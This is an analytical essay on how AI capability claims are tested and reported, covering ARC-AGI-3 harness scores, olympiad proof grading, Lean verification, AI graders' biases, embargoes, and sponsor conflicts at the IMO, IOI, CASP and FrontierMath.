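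OpenAI argued that a test should use the settings its customers use. ARC Prize replied that standard settings keep comparisons between companies fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Both arguments are reasonable, and in September ARC Prize began reporting both kinds of result. Its Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own methods for preserving reasoning and summarising long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for six levels of effort, including these four (with costs rounded to the nearest $100):

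| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the Provider Adapter harness, each step up in effort made the run cheaper, perhaps because a model that figures out a game needs fewer moves. With the Standard harness, costs rose and fell between effort levels, but maximum effort was again the cheapest. The model also did much better there with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, and one run per setting isn't enough to tell whether it was luck.

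All the runs broke ARC Prize's rule that no run on the hidden tasks may cost more than $10,000. Neither the policy nor the announcement explains the exception. The exception was probably justified, since a strict cap would have kept the public from learning what the strongest model could do, but ARC Prize should have disclosed it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* soon omitted the harness label from the sentence announcing that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same model scored 62.7% on the benchmark's own software. That headline overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 38.3% on the public games with similar help, so most of the 99.9% must have come from a better model.

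A later OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in November with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both figures from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). But the summary table in ARC Prize's *Results* lists only "100.00%", with no harness or cost, even though ARC Prize's policy is to label the harness for each result. The standard-harness score is more useful for following progress, because OpenAI's best score with that harness rose by 7.6 points between September and November, while the adapted score had almost no room left to rise.

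### An olympiad gold for 12 cents

Public models also took the 2026 mathematics olympiad paper, at prices that almost anyone could afford. Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, ran eight models in its own harness. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* includes these results:

| Model | Best score out of 42 | Reported price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | $17.20 |
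| Kimi K3 | 35 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | $0.12 |

Cline published the models' full solution traces with their costs, so readers can check the prices. Its summary table doesn't give running times.

The claim of "gold" is less well supported than the price. Cline made several attempts with every model and kept the best score on each problem, but it priced only the best run and didn't state how many attempts it had made. Keeping the best score on each problem can raise the total a lot. A system that fully solves each problem half the time, and otherwise scores zero, averages 21 points. If it keeps the best of three attempts on each problem, it averages almost 37.

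DeepSeek V4 Flash finished one point above the gold cutoff of 29. It solved three problems completely and earned its other nine points from partial solutions, which AI models marked. A single ordinary run graded by the olympiad's own markers could easily have fallen short of gold. The low price is much harder to dispute, because even if Cline had made 20 attempts at the reported price, they would have cost about $2.40 in total.

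### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have some good reasons to keep compute figures private. A rival can estimate a model's efficiency, and perhaps its size, from how many tokens it produced, how many processors it used and how long it took. Full reasoning logs could help the rival train a competing model. A company may also worry that a large computing bill will make a discovery look like the result of brute force.

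None of these reasons justifies hiding the number of attempts or the selection method. If a lab discloses that its model made eight attempts and chose one, readers can interpret the score much better, and the lab reveals almost nothing to rivals about how to build the model.

For more sensitive figures, a company could publish a range. "Between $1,000 and $10,000" is precise enough to show whether a university could afford to repeat the run. A tenfold range is less helpful for the number of attempts, because a system with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and is almost certain to do so in 1,000.

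A company could instead give the exact figures to the adjudicator in confidence, as IOAI medal candidates must do with their logs. The adjudicator could then publish a sentence such as "the run cost less than $5,000 and used fewer than 100 attempts per problem."

A cost cap set in advance works similarly, because anyone who knows the rules knows the most an entrant could have spent. Kaggle can enforce a cap because it runs the programs. ARC Prize gives its Kaggle entrants a computing budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents per task. When a model runs through its developer's API, the developer sets the token price and could lower it to fit the model under the cap, so the organiser should limit tokens as well as dollars.

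Strict disclosure rules may put companies off. In its second round, in June 2026, First Proof accepted only systems built on public models and required permission to publish their outputs, logs and code. Scientific American reported that only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to the tighter rules. But the ban on unreleased models also kept out the companies' strongest systems, so a wish for secrecy may not have been the main reason so few took part.

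### How far an outsider can check

Outsiders can best check a compute figure when they run the system and pay the bill themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers started each system on a fresh rented machine, gave it ten problems and stopped it after 24 hours if it hadn't finished. Each system had to log its input, output and reasoning tokens, but there was no limit on how many it could use. The organisers found that the academic groups' harnesses could improve on the underlying models, but at a substantial cost.

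Even so, the rented machine ran only the harness. The models ran on their developers' hardware, which First Proof could not see. A developer can also make several attempts behind a single API call and return only one answer. The number of calls is therefore only a minimum for the number of attempts, which could be much higher.

Open models are easier to check because anyone with suitable hardware can rerun them and count the tokens. For an internal model, an outsider can at best calculate an upper limit on the compute used. NVIDIA disclosed that it used up to 760 processors on the 2026 informatics olympiad, which had two five-hour days, so it used at most 7,600 processor-hours during the contest. If renting one processor costs $3 an hour, the run cost no more than $22,800. This estimate relies on the company's own processor count and excludes the cost of training.

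The cost of using an unreleased model is partly hypothetical because the model has no price yet. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results at under $2,000 each. An internal version of Astra had done the work, but OpenAI calculated the cost from the token prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, as Willison (2026) noted in *1st August 2026*. If Astra's tokens had sold for three times as much, each result would have cost up to $6,000. With a token count, readers could have recalculated the cost once Astra had its own price.

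Prices also fall so fast that a cost limit soon becomes outdated. In early 2025, the cheaper setting of o3 scored an estimated 4% on ARC-AGI-2, at around $200 a task. By the end of the year, Opus 4.5, the best verified commercial model, scored more than nine times as high at about $2.20 a task. A cap of $200 would have excluded almost nobody by then, and a cap of $2 would have excluded Opus 4.5. Organisers who use a dollar cap should reset it for each round and record the date and token prices with every result, so that readers don't mistake cheaper computing for a better model.

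## Grading by people and by machines with no stake in the result

Cline's 12-cent gold medal depended on nine points that AI models had awarded for partial solutions. Readers would have had to grade the proofs themselves to check those points.

Some contests need very little judgement from a grader. At CASP, software measures how far a predicted protein shape is from the one measured in the laboratory. Programming contests need slightly more, because someone has to choose the test cases. For example, a sorting program that drops one of two equal numbers will pass every test in which no number repeats. A formal proof checker covers all cases at once, but a person has to make sure it is checking the right statement. Proofs in ordinary language need the most judgement, because the grader has to decide whether each step follows and how much credit a broken argument deserves.

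### What a Lean proof guarantees

A proof in Lean is code. A small core program rejects any step that does not follow from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions, regardless of who wrote the proof or how long it is. The mathematician Emily Riehl, writing in Scientific American, imagined receiving a proof in a letter from a stranger. She would have to study every line if it were in prose, but if it were in Lean she would only need to understand the terms in the statement of the theorem.

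But Lean can't check whether that statement matches the original question, and a mismatch can be hard to see. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers. Someone who forgets this can write a statement that looks like the olympiad problem but is easier, or even false. When OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, 42% of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The examiner should also have Lean list the assumptions behind a proof, in case the entrant has added one.

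Even two faithful translations can differ in difficulty. On 16 July 2025, the second day of that year's mathematics olympiad, Joseph Myers published Lean versions of the problems for everyone to use. He wrote in *IMO 2025 problem statements* (Myers, 2025) that companies reporting Lean results should use these or another publicly agreed version, or they would have "earned criticism for evading comparability of their results". Another participant wondered whether the first problem would be easier to prove if the translation used whole numbers instead of points in the plane.

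Myers also pointed out that all five non-geometry problems asked contestants to determine something, such as a number, and not just to prove a given claim. His files therefore have two blanks, one for the answer and one for the proof. Many tests of Lean systems at the time had only a blank for the proof because the organisers had already filled in the answer, which can give away most of the problem. Problem 6 asked for the smallest number of tiles that satisfies certain conditions, and a system given the answer, 2112, would have skipped the step where every language model failed in 2025.

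Leaving the answer blank creates a different loophole. An entrant could fill it in with "the smallest number of tiles that satisfies the conditions", and Lean would accept a one-line proof, because the theorem would be only that the smallest number equals itself. A person has to check that the answer is explicit, or the rules have to require a particular form, such as a whole number written in digits.

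Once the problem statements are correct, marking takes almost no effort. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom ran five AI systems on the benchmark's 68 open problems and got 340 results without a referee. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. People had to make sure the 68 statements were correct, but they won't have to repeat that work for the next model.

Lean would also help people check unofficial claims, such as Deedy Das's report that Axiom Math's system, AxiomProver, scored 42 on the 2026 olympiad paper. AxiomProver writes its proofs in Lean, so anyone with the files could run the checker and compare the six formal statements with the exam paper, without having to trust whoever marked the proofs.

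### Marking a proof by hand

The International Mathematical Olympiad's markers use an unpublished scheme that sets out how many points each partial result earns. Without the scheme, an outside expert can recognise a complete proof but can't know whether the official markers would give an unfinished one two points or three. A company that uses its own markers should therefore report the number of complete solutions and describe any points for partial ones as an estimate.

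MathArena, which tests released models on fresh contest problems, has experts mark the models' proofs and publishes its marking schemes. For example, its scheme for the first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad gives one point for a formula that gives each digit of a number in the problem. Anyone who disputes a mark can point to the line of the scheme they think the marker misapplied.

Experts often disagree even when they use the same marking scheme. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in MathArena's reference solutions to that olympiad, producing 48 flawed proofs. Two experts gave the same mark out of seven on 58% of them, and were within one point on 85% and within two on 94%. The typical gap (the root-mean-square difference) was 1.09 points per problem. If the gaps were independent, the typical gap over a six-problem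 paper would be about 2.7 points, enough to move a borderline entrant from silver to gold. Complete proofs should cause fewer disputes, since the researchers designed these errors to be subtle.

A sound procedure for marking AI proofs would draw on both the olympiad and academic journals:

1. Write the marking scheme before anyone has seen an entry, and publish its hash.
2. Mix the AI solutions with human ones to the same problems, all typed in the same format. Add a few with planted errors to test how carefully the markers read.
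3. Replace the authors' names with random labels, and let only one person who isn't marking hold the key.
4. Have two experts mark each solution without seeing each other's marks.
5. Bring in a third if the first two differ by more than one point, or if the difference would change the headline result.
6. Publish the solutions, the marks and the reasons for them.

If markers disagreed as often as the experts did in the planted-error experiment, about 15% of the solutions would need a third marker under the one-point rule.

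Hiding the authors' names is easier than hiding that a machine wrote the proof. Abouzaid and colleagues collected referees' comments on AI solutions to research problems in June 2026. The solutions tended to spell out routine steps in great detail but rush through the hardest step, sometimes with a phrase such as "standard arguments". They proved things that no mathematician would bother to prove, introduced unnecessary notation, and left out diagrams in a subject where mathematicians rely on them. One system's software also inserted disclaimers into some of its outputs.

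An organiser could have every solution rewritten in a uniform style. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proofs in theoretical computer science, does something like this before its AI judges see a proof. But whoever rewrites a proof may repair a gap or create one. Standardising only the formatting is probably safer, although markers will sometimes guess correctly. They will still find it hard to tell which company's system wrote a proof, which is the information most likely to matter to someone with a stake in the result.

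### First Proof, February 2026

First Proof is a series of tests in which mathematicians set problems that they have solved in their own research but not yet published. In early February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (*First Proof*, 2026) released ten questions, each of which they had answered with a proof of roughly five pages or less. They posted encrypted answers at the same time and decrypted them on 13 February. Anyone could try the questions before then. The organisers set no marking scheme and called the round an experiment, not a benchmark.

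OpenAI and Google DeepMind both posted attempts at all ten problems, and many amateurs and professional mathematicians also took part. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, outside experts credited OpenAI with five correct solutions, matching the company's own revised estimate, and DeepMind's system, Aletheia, with six, though they disagreed about one of Aletheia's. Together, the two companies solved as many as eight problems, at least in part. Public models had solved two in the organisers' own tests, and groups that built harnesses around them added only one more.

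The companies' higher scores were hard to interpret. DeepMind reported no human intervention, but OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) disclosed that staff had sometimes suggested strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. After experts commented on some of the proofs, staff also asked the model to expand or clarify them. Both steps may be sensible in research, but in a test the second lets a grader's feedback improve the answer.

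The problem-setters' comments on the public models' attempts show why experts found the marking difficult. One question asked for a single function that would work in every case, but some attempts found a different function for each case, which is much easier and already known. Another question ruled out a certain kind of formula because it would make the problem trivial, but the best attempt used one anyway. A marker who checked the steps without going back to the question would have missed both faults. Another attempt cited a note on the setter's homepage as a detailed proof, but the note contained only a short sketch. In yet another, Mohammed Abouzaid could tell from the approach that there had to be a gap, but he found it only after a careful reading.

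The easiest problems also turned out to be less original than they seemed. A proof nearly identical to that of the ninth problem already existed, and an older paper contained the main idea behind the best AI answer to the tenth. That answer was still better than the problem setter's own, and the setter planned to borrow from it.

### How First Proof changed its rules

The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the organisers found some of the February solutions nearly impossible to vet and often couldn't tell how much of the work was the AI's. In June they ran the systems themselves and recruited 30 referees. Another round followed in October.

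| | February | June | October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who ran the systems | Entrants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who marked | Informal online discussion | Two or three referees per solution | Two or three referees per solution |
| Marks | None | One of four verdicts | Separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution |
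| Best system | Aletheia, 6 (one disputed) | ProofCouncil, 6 or 7 | ProofCouncil, 9 |

For the June round, the setters agreed not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September. Each also wrote a statement in advance about how new and how difficult the solution was. Richard Schwartz, who set the second problem, adapted it from his published theorem about paper Möbius bands. He wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his. Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by translating his published argument. Without his statement, readers might have thought their solutions were much more original.

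The editors knew which system had produced each solution but gave the referees only an animal name for it, such as Ocelot or Badger. The referees met in person for two days and could ask one another only for clarification. They rated each solution as essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as passes. If a proof had a gap, the referee judged whether a competent mathematician could be trusted to fix it without anyone checking the correction.

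This is close to the procedure above, but it included no human solutions, so referees knew that a machine had written everything they read. Some referees also already knew the problems. One referee for the Möbius problem complained that a solution cited other people's papers but not "mine", which strongly suggests that the referee was Schwartz. A problem's setter knows the subject best, but may be too hard on a proof that copies his work or too quick to accept one that follows his approach. Here, the referees' complaints about copying were all justified, but the solutions still passed because the mathematics was right.

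Reports of the top score in June varied. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) gave it as six out of ten, while Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gave it as "six or seven". In October, First Proof said that ProofCouncil, an academic team's harness, had improved by two problems to reach nine, which implies an earlier score of seven. The "minor revisions" verdict probably caused some of the confusion, because it covered both correct proofs with poor citations and proofs with a small mathematical gap.

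First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes how the October round scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. ProofCouncil got nine problems right and GPT-6 Astra got seven, but a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition. Referees found adequate citations in seven of ProofCouncil's solutions and only four of GPT-6 Astra's. With separate scores, a mathematician who just wants to know whether a lemma is true can look at correctness, and one who wants a publishable paper can also look at exposition and attribution.

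The organisers also introduced negative marks to discourage wrong answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with zero for a problem left blank and 0.5 or more counted as correct. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system should submit only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five problems and got three of the other five right. MerLean, another academic harness, attempted all ten and got four right.

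The headline count ranks MerLean above Siege because blanks and wrong answers both add nothing to it. If every wrong answer had scored −1, Siege would have finished with 1 point and MerLean with −2. Someone who has to check every proof a system produces may well prefer Siege. But if the announcement gives only the number of correct answers, a company that wants a good headline has no reason to let its system leave anything blank.

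### AI graders

Thirty experts spent two days marking 39 solutions in June. At that rate, marking OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take more than 18 such meetings, so developers and benchmark makers have a strong incentive to use AI models instead.

Ospanov and colleagues tested how well this works on their 48 flawed proofs. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 if two sets of marks are identical and 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. A four-point disagreement counts 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. The two human experts scored 0.76. When grading in the ordinary way, every model scored below 0.70 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best scored 0.53 without them. A few smaller models did better without the extra material, because they couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up.

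The researchers also designed a grading method called MABGrader. The model first writes a justification for every possible mark from 0 to 7. It then rates how fair each justification is, returning more often to marks that look promising or that it has rarely examined. The table compares MABGrader with taking the most common mark from 16 ordinary gradings. A positive bias means the model was too generous.

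| Model | Agreement, ordinary | Bias, ordinary | Agreement, MABGrader | Bias, MABGrader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.66 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.45 | +1.38 | 0.63 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | +1.81 | 0.57 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.15 | 0.35 | +0.20 |

Bias is more dangerous than random error because it doesn't average out. A grader that is 1.38 points too generous on each of six flawed proofs adds more than eight points to the total. It can't overmark a perfect proof, so the inflation is worst for systems that earn many of their points from partial solutions, as the 12-cent model did. The strongest models available by October 2026 were well ahead of these graders and may grade better. An organiser should test the current model on proofs that experts have already marked before relying on it.

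Research proofs are harder for AI graders because there is usually no marking scheme and experts leave some assumptions unstated. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) used two of Aletheia's answers to the seventh First Proof problem, one valid and one invalid. Mathematicians in that area take a certain property of the objects for granted, and an AI checker was liable to report the failure to state it as an error while missing the real error. To test whether the checker could find the real error, the researchers had to add the assumption and cut the second half of the invalid answer. An organiser who doesn't already know where the error is can't prepare a proof this way.

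Comparing an AI's conclusion with the published one is much easier than reviewing its proof. A second language model made this comparison for Ansatz, a harness that its developers ran on the October problems, and they acknowledge that it was not a review of the proofs. Such a grade isn't comparable with the referees' scores, because a guess on a true-or-false question will be right half the time.

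Having several AI graders vote can reduce random mistakes. *TCSAlgBench* accepts a proof if at least two of three runs of GPT-5.5 pass it, and has experts audit some of the results. If each run passed 10% of bad proofs, and the runs made their mistakes independently, the vote would accept 2.8% of bad proofs. But three runs of one model are likely to miss the same errors, so the true figure could be close to 10%.

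The problem gets worse when a model grades its own work or that of a closely related model. The Nemotron system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* checks each proof up to 64 times with the same model that wrote it, and accepts the proof only if at least 60 checks remain and all of them rate it correct. If each check had an independent 10% chance of detecting an error, a flawed proof would pass 60 checks about once in 550 times, but an error the model never detects will pass every time. Accepted proofs are therefore especially likely to contain mistakes that a related grader would also miss.

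The Nemotron researchers dealt with part of this by having a separate jury of models score the final proofs in their experiments. If the jurors disagreed, they marked again after seeing one another's assessments, and the lowest mark counted. Ospanov and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a second, synthetic set of flawed proofs, so they did not test it as a grader, citing earlier evidence that models are biased when they validate their own work. *QEDBench* (2026), which compares AI judges with human experts on university-level proofs, collected solutions from five models. Experts marked all the solutions, so researchers can measure whether a judge favours models from its own family.

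For a capability announcement, the safest use of an AI grader is to look for errors before the human markers start. An expert can often quickly confirm a false step that the grader flags, but still has to read the whole proof if it flags nothing.

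## Announcing, correcting and paying for the test

Careful marking is wasted if the announcement claims more than the test showed. In 2025 the IMO's organisers vouched for Google DeepMind's five proofs but not for the system that produced them. Axios then reported that the IMO had certified the model's results. TechCentral wrote that Google DeepMind had worked with the IMO to have its models "graded and certified", which extended the certification from the proofs to the software.

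### Wording the claim

An announcement should name the system, the conditions, the score and the markers, and list what nobody outside the company has checked. Developers most often leave out the list. Suppose a company wants to announce, "Our AI now codes better than the world's best students." An exact version might read:

> In August 2027 our system scored 512 out of 600 on that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, and the top student scored 498. The system was an unreleased model in a harness that wrote up to 2,000 programs per task and submitted at most 50, the students' limit. It had five hours a day, like the students, and no internet access. The olympiad's software graded the programs. This was our only run. Nobody outside the company supervised it or checked our statement that staff did not intervene. We have not tested the model that customers can use.

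That wording is still short enough for a press release. It leaves out "codes better" because six contest tasks provide little evidence about maintaining a large program that other people wrote. The lead over the top student is also only 14 points. When NVIDIA reran its system on the 2026 problems, its scores varied by about 50 points, so this imaginary system could easily have finished behind the student on a second run.

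Newspapers tend to drop caveats, so the most important one belongs in the headline: "Unreleased system outscores top student in unsupervised run".

Organisers can control some of the wording of announcements. At the AI olympiad, only IOAI may compare the models with the human contestants, and its ranking shows which entries the jury has verified. Under its rules, a ranking "shall not constitute certification, endorsement or approval of any AI model" and should not be treated as evidence that a model suits a particular purpose. A hospital choosing software, for example, should not rely on a good result on six contest problems.

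But IOAI also sends winners gold, silver or bronze certificates, and a company is more likely to advertise the medal than the disclaimer. IOAI could require anyone who advertises the medal to print the disclaimer next to it.

### Embargoes

At a school olympiad, an embargo mainly protects the students, whose medals are news for only a day or two. It also gives the markers time to finish, so a company that checks its results carefully doesn't lose out to one that doesn't check at all. The drawback is that the results come out later. IOAI's 2026 timetable allowed three weeks for further entries, then up to a week each for the committee, the jury and the board. Waiting a week does the public almost no harm, but over six weeks a new model may replace the one in the contest.

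The first company to break an embargo gains the most, because reporters treat its result as news and the next one as a follow-up. OpenAI announced its 2025 olympiad result two days before DeepMind, and Willison noted that OpenAI got more publicity for the same score.

Some invented figures show how large a penalty would have to be. Suppose two companies each value announcing first at €10 million, announcing on the same day at €6 million and announcing second at €3 million. If both wait, each gets €6 million. If only one announces early, it gains €4 million and its rival loses €3 million. If both announce early on the same day, each still gets €6 million, but the students lose their day in the news. Waiting is the better choice only if the penalty for announcing early is more than €4 million.

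A deposit large enough to deter a big company would keep out universities and start-ups. An organiser can instead exclude the offender from the next contest, as ImageNet did with Baidu. The company then loses a year of official results, though it can still try the questions once they are public. The organiser can also state publicly that it does not recognise the result. This is easy and immediate, but it matters less if anyone can check the proofs. None of these sanctions would do much to deter a company that never planned to enter.

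It may be easier to remove the advantage of going first. CASP planned to put its 2026 results online one day before its conference, so that everyone's results would appear at once. An olympiad could publish all its AI scores in one table at a set time. A company outside the contest could still announce early, but reporters would know that a full comparison was coming.

An embargo can work when companies have joined the contest. IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings* (2025) record that, during the 2025 informatics olympiad, Australia asked the organisers to enforce their publicity rules strictly because some companies had made claims on social media about other competitions. OpenAI, which had entered the online track, announced its result on 11 August, after the one-week embargo ended.

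### Ten Erdős problems that already had solutions

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, posted on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. But GPT-5 had found the ten solutions in published papers. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing the problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution.

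One of the researchers had earlier written, accurately, that a website listed the problems as open. Weil, a senior colleague, left out that seemingly minor qualification when he summarised the work, and his post described the problems as unsolved. The error arose without anyone inventing a result.

Weil deleted the post after mathematicians objected. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the work, acknowledged that GPT-5 had found only existing solutions, and said he knew how hard it was to search the literature. He had a point. A proof may use different terms from the question, and a mathematician who doesn't find it could spend months repeating the work. OpenAI could have claimed that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems that a well-known list still called open. (AI tools did solve some Erdős problems that were really open soon afterwards.)

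Deleting a false claim stops it from spreading, but people who have already read it may never learn that it was wrong. A better correction leaves the original visible, adds a dated note on what was wrong and what remains true, and is sent to the journalists who repeated the claim. OpenAI's withdrawal of three manuscripts in October 2026, a day after their release, was closer to this standard, because readers could see which papers had failed and why.

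In June 2026 Epoch AI updated its FrontierMath benchmark to address errors in 42% of the problems. Scores from before and after the update are not directly comparable, so an announcement should give the version of the test as well as the version of the model.

### The Leiden Declaration

Many mathematicians object to companies announcing results this way at all. A working group of 16 people wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which grew out of a conference at Leiden University. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

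The declaration objects to press releases and blog posts that announce results without a paper or the information experts need to evaluate them. Companies publish on "market timelines", before other mathematicians can examine the work, and often exaggerate the AI tool's role and understate earlier human contributions. The working group also thinks it misleading to treat success on particular mathematical tasks as a measure of a product's general reasoning.

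It asks mathematicians to disclose the tools and computing they used, credit earlier work and take responsibility for errors. It says that results should still go through peer review and that press releases should only supplement this. Under the heading "Don't believe the hype", it advises policymakers to consult experts, because technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. It also says that companies working with mathematicians should meet the same standards and let employees and contributors speak openly about company policy.

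AI companies could easily meet the demand for papers and disclosure. OpenAI's release of October 2026, which included manuscripts, Lean files and the number of problems attempted, came much closer to meeting it than the company's olympiad announcement the year before. Peer review is less practical for a capability announcement. Mathematics journals often take many months to review a paper, and by then the model may be obsolete. Referees also can't tell from a proof how many attempts the system made or whether anyone helped it.

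The European Mathematical Society declined to endorse the declaration. In the society's statement, *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), its executive committee cited the wide range of views among mathematicians and said the discussion would benefit from more attention to the opportunities AI may create. The committee still called the declaration a valuable contribution. It did not object to the demands about press releases or disclosure, so its decision is weak evidence that it disagrees with them.

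### Sponsors who also compete

OpenAI is a "Diamond sponsor" of the IMO Association, according to the IMO's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Pro for Gold medal and Mirzakhani award winners*, which gives no amount. Google gave the IMO €1 million in 2011 to help pay for the next five olympiads. The last of these took place ten years before Google's AI won gold.

Sponsorship is very unlikely to change the score of a complete proof that anyone can read. It is more likely to affect which companies can take part and whether they are punished for breaking rules, because excluding a company for breaking an embargo may mean turning away a sponsor. There is no public evidence that either company's money has affected a mark or a decision at the IMO.

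At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), money did affect who took part. The president told delegates in 2025 that the IOI had lost a major sponsor, and he thanked three new ones, including OpenAI. In the same report he introduced the AI contest as one of his ideas for raising revenue and broadening the olympiad's reach. Software graded the programs, and nothing suggests that it treated a sponsor's entry differently. But the invitations to companies came out of sponsorship talks, so the organisers had a financial reason to admit them before the rules were ready.

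The IOI can't easily do without sponsorship. Its *International Committee Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* put central sponsorship at roughly €300,000 a year and record that two sponsors had recently withdrawn. The committee also discussed a paid "mirror" contest, in which other students would attempt the same problems. One member warned that this could make the olympiad look commercial and threaten its government support.

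The AI olympiad publishes its fees in advance. Each organisation enters one model free, or two if it sponsors IOAI, and pays €25,000 for each additional model. The fee doesn't depend on the result, which is a good protection, but IOAI earns more when companies enter more models. An entrant may nominate a juror, subject to approval by the existing jury and the board. Only the scientific committee and the board can make binding decisions. No evidence has emerged that fees or nominated jurors affected the 2026 ranking.

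### A gift to CASP

For years, CASP relied on a US government grant. NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* records a $638,990 award for the 2024 fiscal year and a project end date of 31 May 2025. When this funding lapsed, Google DeepMind, whose AlphaFold programs had won CASP's most famous victories, donated to keep the contest going.

John Jumper of Google DeepMind sits on CASP's scientific advisory board, as does David Baker, who also develops prediction methods. DeepMind could in principle use its seat to steer CASP towards problems that suit its programs, or to encourage more lenient assessments. But CASP's independent assessors and open records would make it hard to favour DeepMind's entries without anyone noticing.

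The limited evidence suggests that the gift did not buy favourable treatment. The 2026 round concentrated on problems where deep learning had failed, including immune complexes. The organisers' report on the 2024 round, published after the gift, also described AlphaFold 3's limits plainly. AlphaFold 3 had beaten every entrant in the small-molecule category, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues judged only about half of its predictions there accurate enough for chemists choosing which compound to make next.

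The same report declares no conflicts of interest, and its funding statement names only the US institute. Both statements may be formally correct, since the 2024 round took place before the gift. But the report assesses a DeepMind program, so the organisers should have mentioned the gift and let readers decide whether it mattered.

### FrontierMath

The conflict was more serious with FrontierMath because the sponsor, OpenAI, received the questions. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 as a set of very hard, unpublished problems. The next month, OpenAI reported that o3 had scored just over 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. The public learned that OpenAI had funded the benchmark only after that report (Fortune, 2025).

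Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, which it owned. It had access to the questions and solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50 problems for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the score, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It requested this permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before OpenAI unveiled o3.

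Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know who was paying. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the post that exposed this, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said the contract had prevented the organisation from disclosing the source of the money. Epoch AI later added that it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, which would have been enough for them to consider whether they wanted to help. The two statements are compatible if the contract protected only OpenAI's name.

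OpenAI could have trained o3 on the FrontierMath problems or used them to choose between versions of the model. It said it had not used them to guide o3's development, but outsiders had no way to check this. It also had a verbal agreement with Epoch AI not to train on the material. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's score but could not vouch for it without an independent test, according to The Decoder. When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%, lower than OpenAI had reported. The model version, computing power and set of problems all differed from those in OpenAI's test, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI had misused its access.

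A holdout of 50 problems can detect only a large advantage from having seen the other problems. If a system can solve 25% of such problems, its score on a random 50 will usually fall between about 13% and 37%. Suppose it scores 25% on 250 problems that the developer has seen and 10% on the holdout. That gap is about three standard errors, which would be strong grounds for suspicion, but a gap of five points could easily be chance. OpenAI also had the holdout questions, so its staff could in principle have worked out the answers.

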